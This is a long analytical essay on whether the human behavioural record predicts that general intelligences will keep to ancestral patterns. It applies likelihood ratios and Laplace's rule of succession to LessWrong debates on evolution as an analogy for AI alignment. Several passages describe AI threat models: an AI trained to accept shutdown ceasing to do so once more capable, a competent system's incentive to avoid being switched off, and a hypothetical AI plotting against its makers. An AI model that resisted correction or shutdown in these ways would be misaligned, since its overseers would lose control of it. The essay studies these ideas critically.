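# Whether a long record of normal behaviour shows that general intelligences will keep to ancestral patterns

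## The question and the terms it uses

An argument from a behavioural record predicts what a kind of agent will do from what agents of that kind have done so far. People rely on such arguments when they lend money to a neighbour who has always repaid them. Applied to general intelligences, meaning agents that can solve problems in many different fields, the argument is that they have never left a certain range of behaviour, so they will stay in it. Almost all of the data comes from humans. Most humans have lived in groups, found mates and raised children much as their ancestors did, and most still do.

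The objection is that earlier humans mostly lacked the means to live differently, so their conduct is no guide to agents who have the means. The reply is that the past is the only evidence anyone has, and that none of it is evidence against normality continuing.

Both positions appear in the comments under Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, an essay on LessWrong, the discussion site that has hosted much of this dispute. One commenter held that technology has so far produced few options that people would prefer and that would break the link between human desires and the spread of human genes. The commenter gave uploading a mind to a computer as an example of an option that would break it. An opponent answered that anyone who turns to future technology has already given up the argument from history. That is fair as a rule of debate, but it does not settle what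 a forecaster should expect once the technology arrives.

### Agents, options and patterns

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many fields, including fields that had no part in shaping the agent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines it similarly, as the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, in an article summarised by the philosophy news site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, point to clear cases rather than drawing an exact line. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates. Rocketry is an example of the human ability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, observes in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that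 people reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection first killing off the worst rocket engineers.

An agent of this kind keeps acquiring options. An option is something an agent is able to do, given its knowledge, tools and surroundings. For most of history, nobody understood how diseases worked, and nobody could do much to eradicate one. A visitor in 1500 might have recorded human behaviour accurately and still wrongly concluded that people didn't want to eradicate diseases, when in fact they lacked the option. Humans later eradicated smallpox, out of motives that a commenter under Sotala's essay considers very old: curiosity, altruism and the fear of death.

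The ancestral pattern is the range of behaviour an agent's predecessors showed in the conditions that shaped them. For humans, those were mostly the conditions of small foraging bands, whose members ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it. The range includes infanticide, which Sotala, drawing on *The Anthropology of Childhood*, notes is common in some forager societies. Sotala also notes that foragers tend to have smaller families than farmers, so stopping at two children does not by itself put a modern couple outside the pattern.

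The range of behaviour that counts as ancestral depends on how the behaviour is described. Flying to the Moon was a new act. Sotala replies to examples like this that people settled the Pacific islands by long sea voyages, and that ancient listeners would have easily understood a story about a race to the Moon. This is a reasonable point about motives, but a loose enough description can fit everything humans will ever do into the ancestral pattern, and then the prediction that they will stay in it rules nothing out.

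An opportunity is an occasion on which an agent could have left the ancestral pattern. A common example is the sperm bank, where a regular donor can father hundreds of children and raise none of them, which no forager could do. A healthy man who knows he lives near a sperm bank has an opportunity that his great-grandfather lacked. Counting opportunities takes some care, though, because most men who live near a sperm bank probably could not have become donors. Martin Randall, commenting on Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (published as So8res, 2022), put the acceptance rate between 1 and 10 percent. For such cases, the writer TekhneMakre, in the 2023 dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, suggests asking whether the person would obviously have had more children merely by trying to.

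A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike the situations that shaped an agent or in which people have observed it. The phrase also applies to the behaviour that such a situation brings out. Pale peppered moths are a simple example. Their wings hid them from birds in the English countryside, but when factory soot blackened some cities, the same wings made them easy to see and eat. The moths had not changed, but their surroundings had moved out of distribution.

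Inclusive genetic fitness is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. In Sotala's moth example, 1 percent of a pale moth's offspring survive to breed and each survivor has 300 offspring, so the fitness of the pale moths is 0.01 × 300 = 3. In a sooty city, a gene for dark wings raises survival to 1.33 percent and fitness to about 4. If the two kinds start out equally common, the dark ones make up almost nine tenths of the population seven generations later. Relatives count because they carry many of the same genes, so a woman who feeds her sister's children helps to spread genes that she shares with them. Biologists usually write "inclusive fitness", and a commenter under *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* complains that the longer phrase confuses a property of organisms with a property of genes, which is how common a gene is in a population.

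Keeping to ancestral patterns of behaviour is different from spreading one's genes, but writers on this subject often conflate the two. A man who ignores sperm banks behaves as his ancestors did, but he forgoes the enormous gain in fitness he could get by donating every week, which none of his ancestors did. The same life can therefore count as normal on one measure and as a failure on the other, so it matters which measure an argument uses.

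### When an observation is evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable on that hypothesis than on a rival. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more probable. It is the probability of the observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The likelihood ratio is P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂), where E is the observation, H₁ and H₂ are the two hypotheses, and P(E | H₁) is the probability of E if H₁ is true. A ratio above 1 favours H₁, a ratio below 1 favours H₂, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The odds of H₁ against H₂ after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

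Suppose a family wants to know whether its new dog steals food. They leave a roast on the table, go out for an hour and come back to find it untouched. A well-behaved dog would leave the roast alone nine times in ten, and a thief perhaps three times in ten. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the family initially thought the dog was equally likely to be well behaved or a thief, they should now think it is three times as likely to be well behaved.

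On another evening they shut the dog in the garden before they go out. The roast is again untouched, but a dog that steals food would have been as certain to leave it alone as a well-behaved one. The ratio is 1 / 1 = 1, and a hundred such evenings would not raise it. The objection to the simple inference is that most of human history resembles the evenings when the dog is shut outside.

### Three claims about the record

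People who doubt the simple inference may be making any of three claims, and the likelihood ratio helps to keep them apart.

One view is that the record provides no evidence, because neither the agents that would stay in the pattern nor those that would leave it have had the opportunity to leave. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Soares comes close to this view in discussing GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. He writes that its ability to learn correct answers to moral questions is "not much evidence either way" about the difficulty of alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend.

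A milder claim is that the record is weak evidence for continued normality. On this view, agents had some opportunities to depart from ancestral patterns and mostly didn't take them, so the likelihood ratio is somewhat above 1. Sotala comes close to this position, suggesting that one might read human evolution as weak evidence that an AI will keep serving human values as its abilities grow.

The boldest claim is that the record is evidence of a coming departure from ancestral patterns. TekhneMakre makes this claim about humans, arguing that people's stated and felt intentions are historical facts too, and that some people already hope to abandon DNA. A commenter under Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* made the same point by describing two possible worlds. In one, human drives serve genetic fitness only while the environment stays fairly close to the ancestral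 one and human power stays limited. In the other, they serve it regardless. The commenter counted low birth rates in developed countries as evidence that we live in the first.

A clean record cannot support this last claim by itself. If agents stay in the pattern whatever their options, a clean record is certain. If they would leave given the chance, a clean record is at most equally probable, and less probable if they have had chances. The clean record alone therefore gives a likelihood ratio of at least 1 in favour of staying. Evidence that agents would leave has to come from finer details of the past, such as what agents say they want or what they did with the few new options they had.

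Showing that earlier people lacked options may bring the ratio down to 1, but that only returns the forecast to where it stood before anyone looked at the record. It does not make a departure likely. On the other side, nothing in the past counts against normality, but the same is true of the dog in the garden.

No one can consistently dismiss a reassuring observation if they would have treated the opposite observation as evidence. If bad moral answers from GPT would have been evidence that alignment is hard, for example, then good answers must be at least slight evidence that it is easy. Soares expects the charge that his view is unfalsifiable, and replies that he is naming in advance some observations that would not change his mind. That is consistent only if the opposite observations would not have changed his mind either. He seems to accept this, since he writes "either way."

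### Why forecasters of AI care

Humans are the one general intelligence whose origin anyone can study. Natural selection produced them by keeping whatever variations did well. Developers produce AI systems in a loosely similar way, through training that makes many small adjustments to a model, each meant to improve its score. Forecasters therefore often use human evolution as a model for AI training. An AI is corrigible if it is willing to let people correct it or switch it off. The question behind the comparison, as Thomas Kwa puts it in a comment on a post by So8res, is whether an AI that developers select for corrigibility while it is less capable than a human will remain corrigible out of distribution, once it is more capable than any human.

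Soares predicts that at some point an AI will start to succeed in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that by default its good behaviour will not extend to those fields along with its skill. He calls this point the "sharp left turn". His central analogy is human evolution. Selection for genetic fitness left apes with hunger and sexual pleasure, which led to offspring in their surroundings. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they invented condoms and went on enjoying good food rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of fitness. Soares also argues, without relying on evolution, that systems can learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different training tasks. They therefore tend to become competent from many starting points, but nothing comparable draws their goals towards the ones their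 makers prefer. He adds that a competent system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Soares invents a company, OpenMind, to show how an excellent record could mislead people. Its systems pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from games, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn, and its training to accept shutdown fails. In terms of the likelihood ratio, Soares is assuming that a system that will stay well behaved and one that will not would both have passed OpenMind's tests. This assumption is the step most open to challenge, because it depends on what the tests were and whether any of them gave the systems a real opportunity to misbehave.

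Others reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that in other animals what each generation learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information forward. In the comments under So8res he adds that natural selection could adjust the brain's learning process and its rewards, but not the values a person later formed, and that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness for any desire to attach to. Training, by contrast, acts directly on an AI's thinking, and the AI will presumably have a concept of human values during training. James Payor answered that training, like natural selection, selects for results regardless of how they are produced. If Pope is right, the way evolution turned out for humans gives no reason for either worry or reassurance about AI.

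Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review from January 2025, compares Soares's claim with the opposite one, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AIs will have and how closely people will supervise them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, writes of controlling both the motivations of AIs and their options. Supervision works partly by limiting a system's options. Effective limits make the system safer, but for the same reason they make its record weaker evidence of what it would do without them.

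## Human reproduction so far

In October 2023 Jacob Cannell posted *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* on LessWrong. Soares had treated human evolution as a warning, because selection for fitness produced minds that care about other things. Cannell looked at the same history and saw a success. His critics in the comments included TekhneMakre and Steven Byrnes, and later that month he and TekhneMakre continued the argument in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*

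### The population argument

Cannell treats natural selection as an optimiser, a process that pushes the world towards a high score on some measure. His measure is roughly the number of copies of the genes that define humans. He sets the scale so that a typical great ape species scores 1, and puts humans above 10,000. A score of zero means extinction, the outcome that the people he is answering fear from AI.

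Population figures support his claim, though they are limited evidence. At the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago, there were between one and ten million humans, by common estimates. The population reached one billion around 1800 and now exceeds eight billion. No other great ape species has more than a few hundred thousand members in the wild.

In the dialogue Cannell puts the inference in symbols. Let W₀ be the world before human brains began to reshape it and W_T the world today. B is whatever brains aim at, and E is the score by the standard of genetic fitness. Then

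W_T = opt(W₀, B)

E(W_T) = large

People reshaped the world in pursuit of B, and the result scores very high on E. Cannell grants that nobody can measure the gap between B and E directly, because human aims vary from person to person and are too complicated to write down. But he argues that the gap, whatever it is, has done little damage.

Cannell doesn't expect every individual to reproduce. In many species only a tiny fraction of animals breed at all, and selection works through those failures. He also thinks the human brain has several overlapping mechanisms that favour reproduction, so some can fail in many people without harming the species. A few people consciously want as many descendants as possible, including men who have risked prison to father children through sperm donation. Cannell says their genes would spread if everything else began to fail.

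One commenter suggested that human drives might serve fitness only in surroundings like the ancestral ones. Cannell replied that those surroundings disappeared about ten thousand years ago and that human numbers have exploded since, which he regards as the dominant evidence. This is his best point, because the change in surroundings, at least, was a real test. Farmers and city dwellers lived in conditions that had not shaped their drives, and they could have dwindled, but they multiplied.

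The harder the test was to pass, the more it shows. The human population grew from five million to eight billion in 12,000 years, doubling about once every 1,100 years on average. At 25 years to a generation, that means roughly 2.03 children per woman survived to adulthood, when two would have kept the population level. This growth could have come from people who wanted as many children as possible and lost most of them to disease, or from people who mostly wanted other things and had children along the way.

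TekhneMakre offers an explanation of the second kind. Humans build technology for their own reasons, technology gives them power, and a more powerful species has more members for a time. TekhneMakre argues that finding out what people want requires looking at what they do once they no longer need to pursue power as a means. Cannell objected that "for a time" assumes the decline that is in dispute. He is right about the phrase, but the explanation works without it. If people who care about descendants and people who care about comfort would both have taken up farming and medicine, population growth is only weak evidence of which one people care about.

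A commenter on Cannell's side proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle exceed humans, because humans breed them for food. Cattle are an awkward example for that side, because their numbers would soon fall sharply if farmers stopped wanting beef and milk. We can't tell from a population's size alone what has kept it large or whether that cause will last.

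### What natural selection promotes

TekhneMakre's first complaint was that Cannell's post used the wrong measure. Within a species, natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. TekhneMakre imagines a gene whose carriers have slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but each copy of the gene slightly reduces everyone's number of offspring. The gene spreads until every member has it, even if the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects vanishes, although it would have made the species more numerous.

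Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose non-carriers multiply by 1.02 per generation while the gene is rare, but by only 0.92 once almost everyone has it. Carriers always leave 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene gives an individual a reproductive advantage at every stage. At the start, carriers multiply by 1.05 × 1.02 = 1.07 per generation. At the end, they multiply by 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.97, so the whole population shrinks by about 3 percent per generation.

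Another commenter found this measure absurd because it would give a perfect score to a gene that cut a population from a million to ten, as long as every survivor carried it. Cannell answered that groups and species also multiply or die out, so selection at those larger scales works against such genes. TekhneMakre agreed that this happens but argued that nearly all the selection that built human brains took place within the species. Cannell thought this was irrelevant, because a large corporation still pursues profit even if most of its innovation comes from competition among its own staff.

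Each measure suits a different question. Relative frequency cannot measure how well a whole species has done, because the shares of rival genes always add up to 100 percent, so Cannell needs something like a head count to say that humanity has done well. But TekhneMakre was asking whether individual people take the chances they have to spread their genes, and a head count reveals little about that.

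Commenting on So8res, Ben Pace pointed out that doctors can now remove a woman's eggs, store them and implant them in other women. He guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and a few could have tens of thousands. If people were trying to maximise their fitness, he argued, a market in pregnancies would have appeared as soon as the technology existed. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that a woman who tried this would face public condemnation, and her children might too. She also counted a person's own fear as a limit on their options. The backlash is a real obstacle, so the missing market is weaker evidence than Pace supposed that people aren't maximising fitness. Counting fear as a limit is more doubtful. If whatever stops people from wanting to do something also removes the option, then nobody ever declines an option, and no behaviour could show what people want.

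### Options humans have not had

Byrnes tried to split the dispute into claims that people could accept or reject separately. In a comment on Cannell's post, he wrote that nearly everyone agrees that an agent trained by a process that rewards some result X might want X, but will not necessarily. People disagree about how likely the agent is to fail catastrophically to bring about X if its makers take no special care. Byrnes guessed that Soares would put this at perhaps 90 percent for advanced AI, but no higher. Byrnes's own estimate was about 50 percent for the kind of AI he expected, and he refused to give one for learning processes in general.

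Cannell disputed even the part that Byrnes thought everyone accepted. He said that a Sumerian in 1000 BC who lived for the success of children and kin wanted reproductive fitness in every sense that matters, even though the concept of inclusive fitness dates only from 1964. Byrnes replied that this helps only if we also assume that an agent pursuing something closely related to fitness will go on achieving high fitness.

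Byrnes thought this would hold for some pairs of goals and fail badly for others. He argued that the more an agent can invent technology and reshape itself and the world, the more situations it can reach in which X and Y diverge. This is the general form of the argument from new options. He agreed with Cannell that humans today are far from catastrophic failure. But he gave the example of all future humans uploading themselves, which would reduce their fitness to zero, at least if fitness means copies of actual DNA molecules.

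Another commenter added that people might use gene editing to replace their inherited genes with ones they preferred. The commenter conceded that neither step is certain, but argued that anyone who built an AI too clever to control would be alarmed if it considered destroying everything they valued a reasonable thing to do someday. On this view, a claim that evolution has solved alignment must show that the solution holds however capable the agent becomes. A third commenter compared natural selection to an AI developer who has switched on a superintelligence and observes that it hasn't killed them yet.

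Cannell gave them all a similar answer. "For rational minds, evidence is strictly historical," he wrote, and none of these things has happened. He was applying the argument that the past contains no evidence against normality to the survival of the species. He argued that critics reason in a circle when they predict that humans will abandon DNA and then use that prediction to show that alignment is hard. He pointed to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data so far and favours the simple ones. It changes those weights only in response to new data, not its own forecasts.

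The rule is correct, but it doesn't refute the argument from new options. Solomonoff induction also predicts unprecedented events when the best explanations of the past imply them. And the critics don't have to treat uploading as an observation. They rely on the historical fact that earlier people lacked the machinery to upload a mind. Because no one could have done it, the absence of uploading so far is equally likely whether or not people would choose it, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Similarly, there was no record of anyone telling a lie in words before people had language.

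That makes the critics' case only as strong as Cannell's. To strengthen it they need evidence of what people would choose, and one commenter tried to supply it. The commenter said that nearly everyone whose views they knew wanted to transcend biological life or end it, that rich people bought yachts instead of paying for more offspring, and that most of those racing to build superhuman AI were not doing it to have more descendants. The commenter also pointed to low birth rates in rich countries. Cannell thought the opinions of the commenter's acquaintances were about as useful for predicting the future as opinions from 1900 would have been for predicting 2023. He added that most people who hope to move beyond biology would find the idea of ending biological life abhorrent.

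The commenter had already admitted that the sample might represent people involved in AI better than it represented humanity, so it is weak evidence, though it is evidence about the past. Cannell himself belongs in the sample. After Byrnes raised uploading, Cannell wrote that "we'd hope that there is some decoupling eventually", since otherwise life would consist of being fruitful and multiplying forever. A critic took this as an admission that he too wanted something other than what selection had favoured. Cannell partly agreed, writing that he was somewhat misaligned by the narrow standard of DNA molecules, though he was having children and in any case was not a species.

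### Genes or the information in them

He answered the uploading example more fully by changing what counts as a copy. He imagined computers storing all the information now in human DNA, and simulated people then multiplying in enormous numbers. He thought it obvious that the information matters more than the molecules. On this view, humanity could leave biology behind and still be hugely successful at replicating.

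Byrnes answered that one cannot tell from history which of these quantities selection was promoting. Everything that has happened so far is exactly what one would expect if selection rewarded copies of DNA molecules in the physical world. The same is true if it also rewarded copies in accurate simulations, or copies in any format that works as DNA does, or any of indefinitely many other quantities. Until now, the same events have raised all these quantities together. If people uploaded themselves, some quantities would rise sharply and others would drop to zero.

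TurnTrout had made nearly the same point a year earlier, in the comments under an essay by Soares (So8res). Soares had asked there whether parents would protest if their children were going to move to silicon and lose their genomes, and expected that most would not. TurnTrout replied that the training ancestral humans received was equally compatible with a goal of spreading genomes and a goal of spreading the relevant information patterns in any material. Soares had gone further in the essay, saying that natural selection cannot want either. This didn't reassure Soares, because an AI might look at its makers' confused wishes and conclude the same about them.

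Cannell can choose to count information, but each additional format he accepts as a copy leaves fewer futures that would count as failures. One of his critics warned that a vague enough notion of DNA would turn almost any outcome into a success. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* argued that humans may well be in line with natural selection in a broad sense, but that this supports only the prediction that AI will eventually be very good at surviving. It doesn't show that AI will do what its makers intended.

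The choice of measure matters for the human forecast too. The question of whether people will go on living, mating and raising children much as their ancestors did is about bodies and families. A trillion simulated minds carrying human genetic information might satisfy Cannell's measure, but they would be very far from the ancestral pattern.

### The missing extinct civilisations

Cannell's second argument drew on species other than humans. If intelligence often turned a species against its own reproduction, he wrote, there should be remains of species that became intelligent and then died out. He pictured clever dinosaurs that suddenly disappeared, ruined cities built by relatives of the elephant, and a lost Atlantis of whales. As far as he knew, nobody had found any such remains.

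One reader replied that the absence has at least three possible explanations. Intelligent species may seldom turn against reproduction, as Cannell thinks. Intelligence may be so rare that no earlier species had it. Or intelligent species may usually leave biology behind, so that the first to appear is also the last, and humans are that species. The reader favoured a mixture of the last two.

The remains also might not survive. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that had existed many millions of years ago. They concluded that its buildings and tools would probably be impossible to find. Cities cover less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface, and the oldest large area of land still exposed, in the Negev desert, is only about 1.8 million years old.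 Bones are not much more reliable. Collectors have only a few thousand nearly complete specimens of all the dinosaurs that ever lived, and a species that lasted no longer than *Homo sapiens* has so far might leave no fossils at all.

Schmidt and Frank thought chemical traces more promising. An industrial society that burned fossil fuels would leave a thin layer of sediment with an unusual mix of carbon isotopes, and perhaps plastics or other synthetic compounds. But some natural events, including a sudden warming about 56 million years ago, have left partly similar layers. Schmidt and Frank strongly doubted that any earlier industrial civilisation had existed, but by their analysis the lack of ruins is a poor reason for that doubt. A species that lost interest in offspring before it built factories would be even harder to detect.

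More recent toolmakers did leave remains. Neanderthals were intelligent, and researchers usually attribute their extinction to small numbers, a changing climate and competition with modern humans rather than a loss of interest in children. This slightly supports Cannell's view, but Neanderthals had few of the options that the critics' argument depends on.

The next difficulty is that a species must exist to look for ruins. Suppose that on 500 of 1,000 planets like Earth, a species became intelligent long before the present inhabitants evolved. If intelligence usually ends in self-extinction, 450 of these species might have died out, while 50 still dominate their planets. If it usually doesn't, 50 might have died out, while 450 remain. Newcomers like humans could probably evolve only where no older species was dominant, which leaves 950 planets in the first case and 550 in the second.

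If ruins always survived, newcomers would find none on 500 of the 950 planets (53 percent) in the first case and on 500 of the 550 (91 percent) in the second. The likelihood ratio would be 0.91 / 0.53, or about 1.7 in Cannell's favour. If newcomers found the ruins of only one dead species in twenty, the percentages would rise to 97.6 and 99.5, and the ratio would fall to 1.02. These proportions are invented, and a world with many earlier intelligent species would produce a larger ratio in Cannell's favour if their ruins lasted. But if as little lasts as Schmidt and Frank think, the absence of ruins is very weak evidence for Cannell's view.

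They may be worth less than that. The calculation ignores the absence of an older intelligent species on Earth today because it assumes humans could not have observed anything else. If humans could have evolved alongside such a species, its absence is evidence that intelligence usually ends itself, since a species that had kept its interest in offspring would be more likely to have survived. Assuming one ruin in twenty is found, newcomers would see neither ruins nor rivals on about 928 of the 1,000 planets if intelligence usually ended itself, and on about 548 if it seldom did.

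Observer selection also affects the population argument. Cannell acknowledges that humans would not be here if their lineage had ended itself, so their survival alone cannot count for much. He could answer that they have done far more than survive, but large populations contain more observers. Suppose a hundred species became intelligent, 99 of them dwindled to 10,000 members each, and one grew to eight billion. More than 99.9 percent of all individuals would belong to the one large species. Whether people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers is disputed, but if they should, belonging to a large population is weaker evidence that large populations are the usual outcome.

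In a footnote, Cannell uses observer selection to support his own position. He suggests that successful civilisations will probably run many simulations of their past, so most people who seem to live at a moment like the present are living in the history of a civilisation that succeeded. Because this argument depends on a prediction about future civilisations, it cannot count as evidence under the rule he applied to his critics.

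### What each side would count as evidence

In his exchange with TekhneMakre, Cannell wrote that alignment has failed only if the species goes extinct. He would therefore accept the remains of species that had died out by choice as evidence of failure, if anyone found them. He cannot get the same evidence about humans, because no human would be left to record it, so anyone who applies this test to their own species will find that the species has passed.

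Cannell did allow one other kind of evidence. A commenter suggested that if an AI's makers could read its internal states and saw that it was plotting to kill them, this would be evidence of danger even while the makers were still alive. Cannell agreed, because the makers would have observed the plan and not merely predicted it. This brings him close to TekhneMakre, who counts people's present intentions as part of the historical evidence about them. They disagree here about how far to trust what people say they intend. Surveying what people want, or closely observing what they do as each new option arrives, could reduce this disagreement.

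Byrnes said that humans could have turned out far more devoted to fitness, with men paying their life savings to donate sperm, or far less, with nobody caring about their biological children. He thought that he and Cannell could both accept this. Cannell compares actual people with the second case and is impressed by how well they have done, while his critics compare them with the first.

The dialogue convinced TekhneMakre that nobody can be misaligned with natural selection in the way that an AI can be misaligned with its makers, because natural selection does not plan and has no preferences about the distant future. TekhneMakre still had the original worry but restated it as one about a process that selects hard for X and produces an agent that plans and pursues Y. Y resembles X under the conditions where the selection took place, but once the agent leaves those conditions, its pursuit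 of Y comes at the expense of X. Cannell kept measuring how much X there is in the world, while TekhneMakre was asking what the agent is trying to do. Their answers are compatible, because an agent can want Y and still produce a great deal of X for thousands of years.

They also had different AIs in mind. Cannell compared humanity with a large population of AIs, whose separate faults would partly cancel out. For a single AI that suddenly took over the world, he thought the better comparison was a medieval person who gained control of everything by magic. He put the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at between 50 and 90 percent, and said this still left a high risk of doom. Byrnes considered natural selection too unlike the training of future AI to be useful evidence either way.

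The disagreement about the future was partly about how much counts as success. The commenter who had listed signs that people want to leave biology behind expected the future to contain about 1 percent of what natural selection would favour if it could favour anything, and called that a failure. Cannell replied that nobody calls a person with $100 billion a failure at being wealthy because the theoretical maximum is $100 trillion. He would count it as a partial success if a few million people remained in biological bodies, or in detailed simulations, after everyone else had moved on. In that future, more than 99.9 percent of today's population, or their descendants, would have left the ancestral pattern. So even if Cannell is right about success so far, that is not yet a reason to expect most people to go on living as their ancestors did.

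## The sunrise, the chicken and the emerald

Cannell told his critics that evidence is strictly historical. Someone who agrees still needs a way to forecast from history, and philosophers have argued about how to do that since the eighteenth century. Their best-known examples are a sun that has always risen, a chicken that a farmer has always fed, and emeralds that have always been green.

### Laplace's sunrise

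In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, a translation of a work from 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1902) calculated how sure people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far.

He first worked through a small case. An urn holds two balls, each of them black or white. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. Either one ball is white or both are. With one white ball, this result would occur a quarter of the time, and with two it would occur every time. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, their probabilities are now 1/5 and 4/5. The chance that a third draw is also white is therefore (1/5 × 1/2) + (4/5 × 1) = 9/10.

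For the sunrise, Laplace replaced the two possibilities with a continuous range. Let q be the chance that the sun rises on any given day, and suppose that before anyone has seen a sunrise, every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given q, the probability of n sunrises in a row is qⁿ. Averaging over all the values of q gives

P(n in a row) = ∫₀¹ qⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1)

By the same step, the probability of n + 1 in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by the probability of n in a row gives the chance of one more sunrise after n of them:

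P(next one | n so far) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Mathematicians call this the rule of succession. Laplace assumed 5,000 years of sunrises, about 1.8 million, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day.

The rule extends easily to longer forecasts. The probability of n + m sunrises in a row is 1/(n + m + 1), so

P(next m all happen | n so far) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Suppose that 10,000 human generations, or about 250,000 years at 25 years each, all kept to the ancestral pattern. Under this rule, the chance that the next generation will too is 10,001/10,002, or 99.99 percent. The chance that the next hundred generations all will is 99 percent. For the next 10,000 it is 10,001/20,001, almost exactly 50 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero as the forecast lengthens. A person using the rule can therefore be nearly certain that their grandchildren will live normally,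 but can give only even odds that the pattern will last as long again as it already has.

The 50 percent figure depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption. He spread his belief evenly over every value of q, which gave no weight to the possibility that q is exactly 1 and the pattern never breaks. Suppose a forecaster gives half of their belief to that possibility and spreads the other half as Laplace did. After 10,000 normal generations, their belief that the pattern never breaks is 99.99 percent, and the chance that the next 10,000 generations are all normal is 99.995 percent. Both calculations use the same record, so the difference between 50 percent and 99.995 percent comes entirely from the starting assumptions.

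### The problem of unlike cases

Both forecasters treat the generations as repeated tosses of one coin. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. In the encyclopedia article *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to make precise the old assumption that the future resembles the past.

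One way to check whether one believes that human generations are exchangeable is to imagine learning that exactly one of 20,000, past and future, left the ancestral pattern, without learning which. If they are exchangeable, the 400th generation, whose members had fire and stone tools, is as likely to be the exception as the first generation whose members can copy their minds into computers. Few people on either side of the dispute would bet on these two generations at equal odds.

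Laplace knew that his method needed similar cases. He wrote that if we change the coin at every throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future". New options are a smaller change than a new coin, since the people who get them have much the same brains as their grandparents. But new options do change the circumstances in which people choose, and the rule of succession has no term for that.

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that the rule hardly ever fits a real problem, and that it doesn't fit the sunrise. Laplace treated each sunrise as a separate toss, but the Earth's rotation links them all, so the sun will rise every day until some cosmic disaster and perhaps never afterwards.

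Norton's other example is waking up in the morning. A man of 20 has done it about 7,300 times and a woman of 100 about 36,500 times. By Laplace's rule, the risk of not waking tomorrow is about 1 in 7,300 for him and 1 in 36,500 for her, so she should be five times as safe. Norton's figures from American mortality tables put the risk at about 1 in 311,000 for him and 1 in 1,000 for her, which makes her about 300 times as likely to die overnight despite her longer record of waking up.

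One fix is to count only like cases, meaning generations that had an opportunity to leave the ancestral pattern. If only three of the 10,000 generations had one, and all three stayed, the rule gives a probability of 4/5, or 80 percent, that the next generation with an opportunity will stay too. The probability that the next three such generations will all stay is 4/7, or 57 percent. If no generation had ever had an opportunity, the rule would give 1/2 for the first one that did, the same probability Laplace starts with before any observations.

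Every generation is the first to have something, such as printing or umbrellas, but a forecaster who sorts each one into its own class will learn nothing from the past. Anyone who sets a case apart therefore needs a reason to think the difference affects the behaviour in question. Umbrellas, for example, gave people no new way of doing without children, so they are no reason to set a generation apart when forecasting whether people will have children.

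### Russell's chicken

Bertrand Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, gave the standard example of a regular pattern that breaks. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. If the chicken had used Laplace's rule, its confidence in being fed would have grown every day, and after 100 days it would have been at its highest, 101/102 or about 99 percent, on the day the man killed it.

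More days of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose that farmers who raise chickens for meat kill them in the twentieth week, and that farmers who keep them as pets never do. Both kinds of farmer feed their birds daily for the first nineteen weeks, so each feeding has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the bird learns nothing about which farm it lives on. A bird that is still being fed in week 21 can be sure that it is a pet, but only if it knows how the two kinds of farmer behave.

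The chicken did not know why the man fed it. Laplace noted that this kind of knowledge also matters to his own sunrise odds, which are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Norton suggests that Laplace may have meant his figure only as a very modest minimum.

Knowing the cause helps partly because it lets us use evidence from other cases with the same cause. In the chapter *On Induction*, Russell says that the sunrise is one instance of the laws of motion, which have countless others. He also contrasts those laws with the rule that unsupported bodies fall. Balloons break the rule, but the laws that explain why most things fall also explain why balloons rise. "People raise children" looks more like the rule about falling bodies than like a law of motion. An account of what moves people to raise children might explain both why most have done so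 and when they would stop.

Norton holds that all good inferences from experience depend on facts about their subject, which no general formula can replace. If winters have always been snowy, future winters will probably be snowy too, provided the climate isn't changing. If it is warming, the inference fails no matter how long the record is. A forecast that people will keep to the ancestral pattern likewise depends on whether they have kept to it because they want what it consists of or because it was the available way to get other things.

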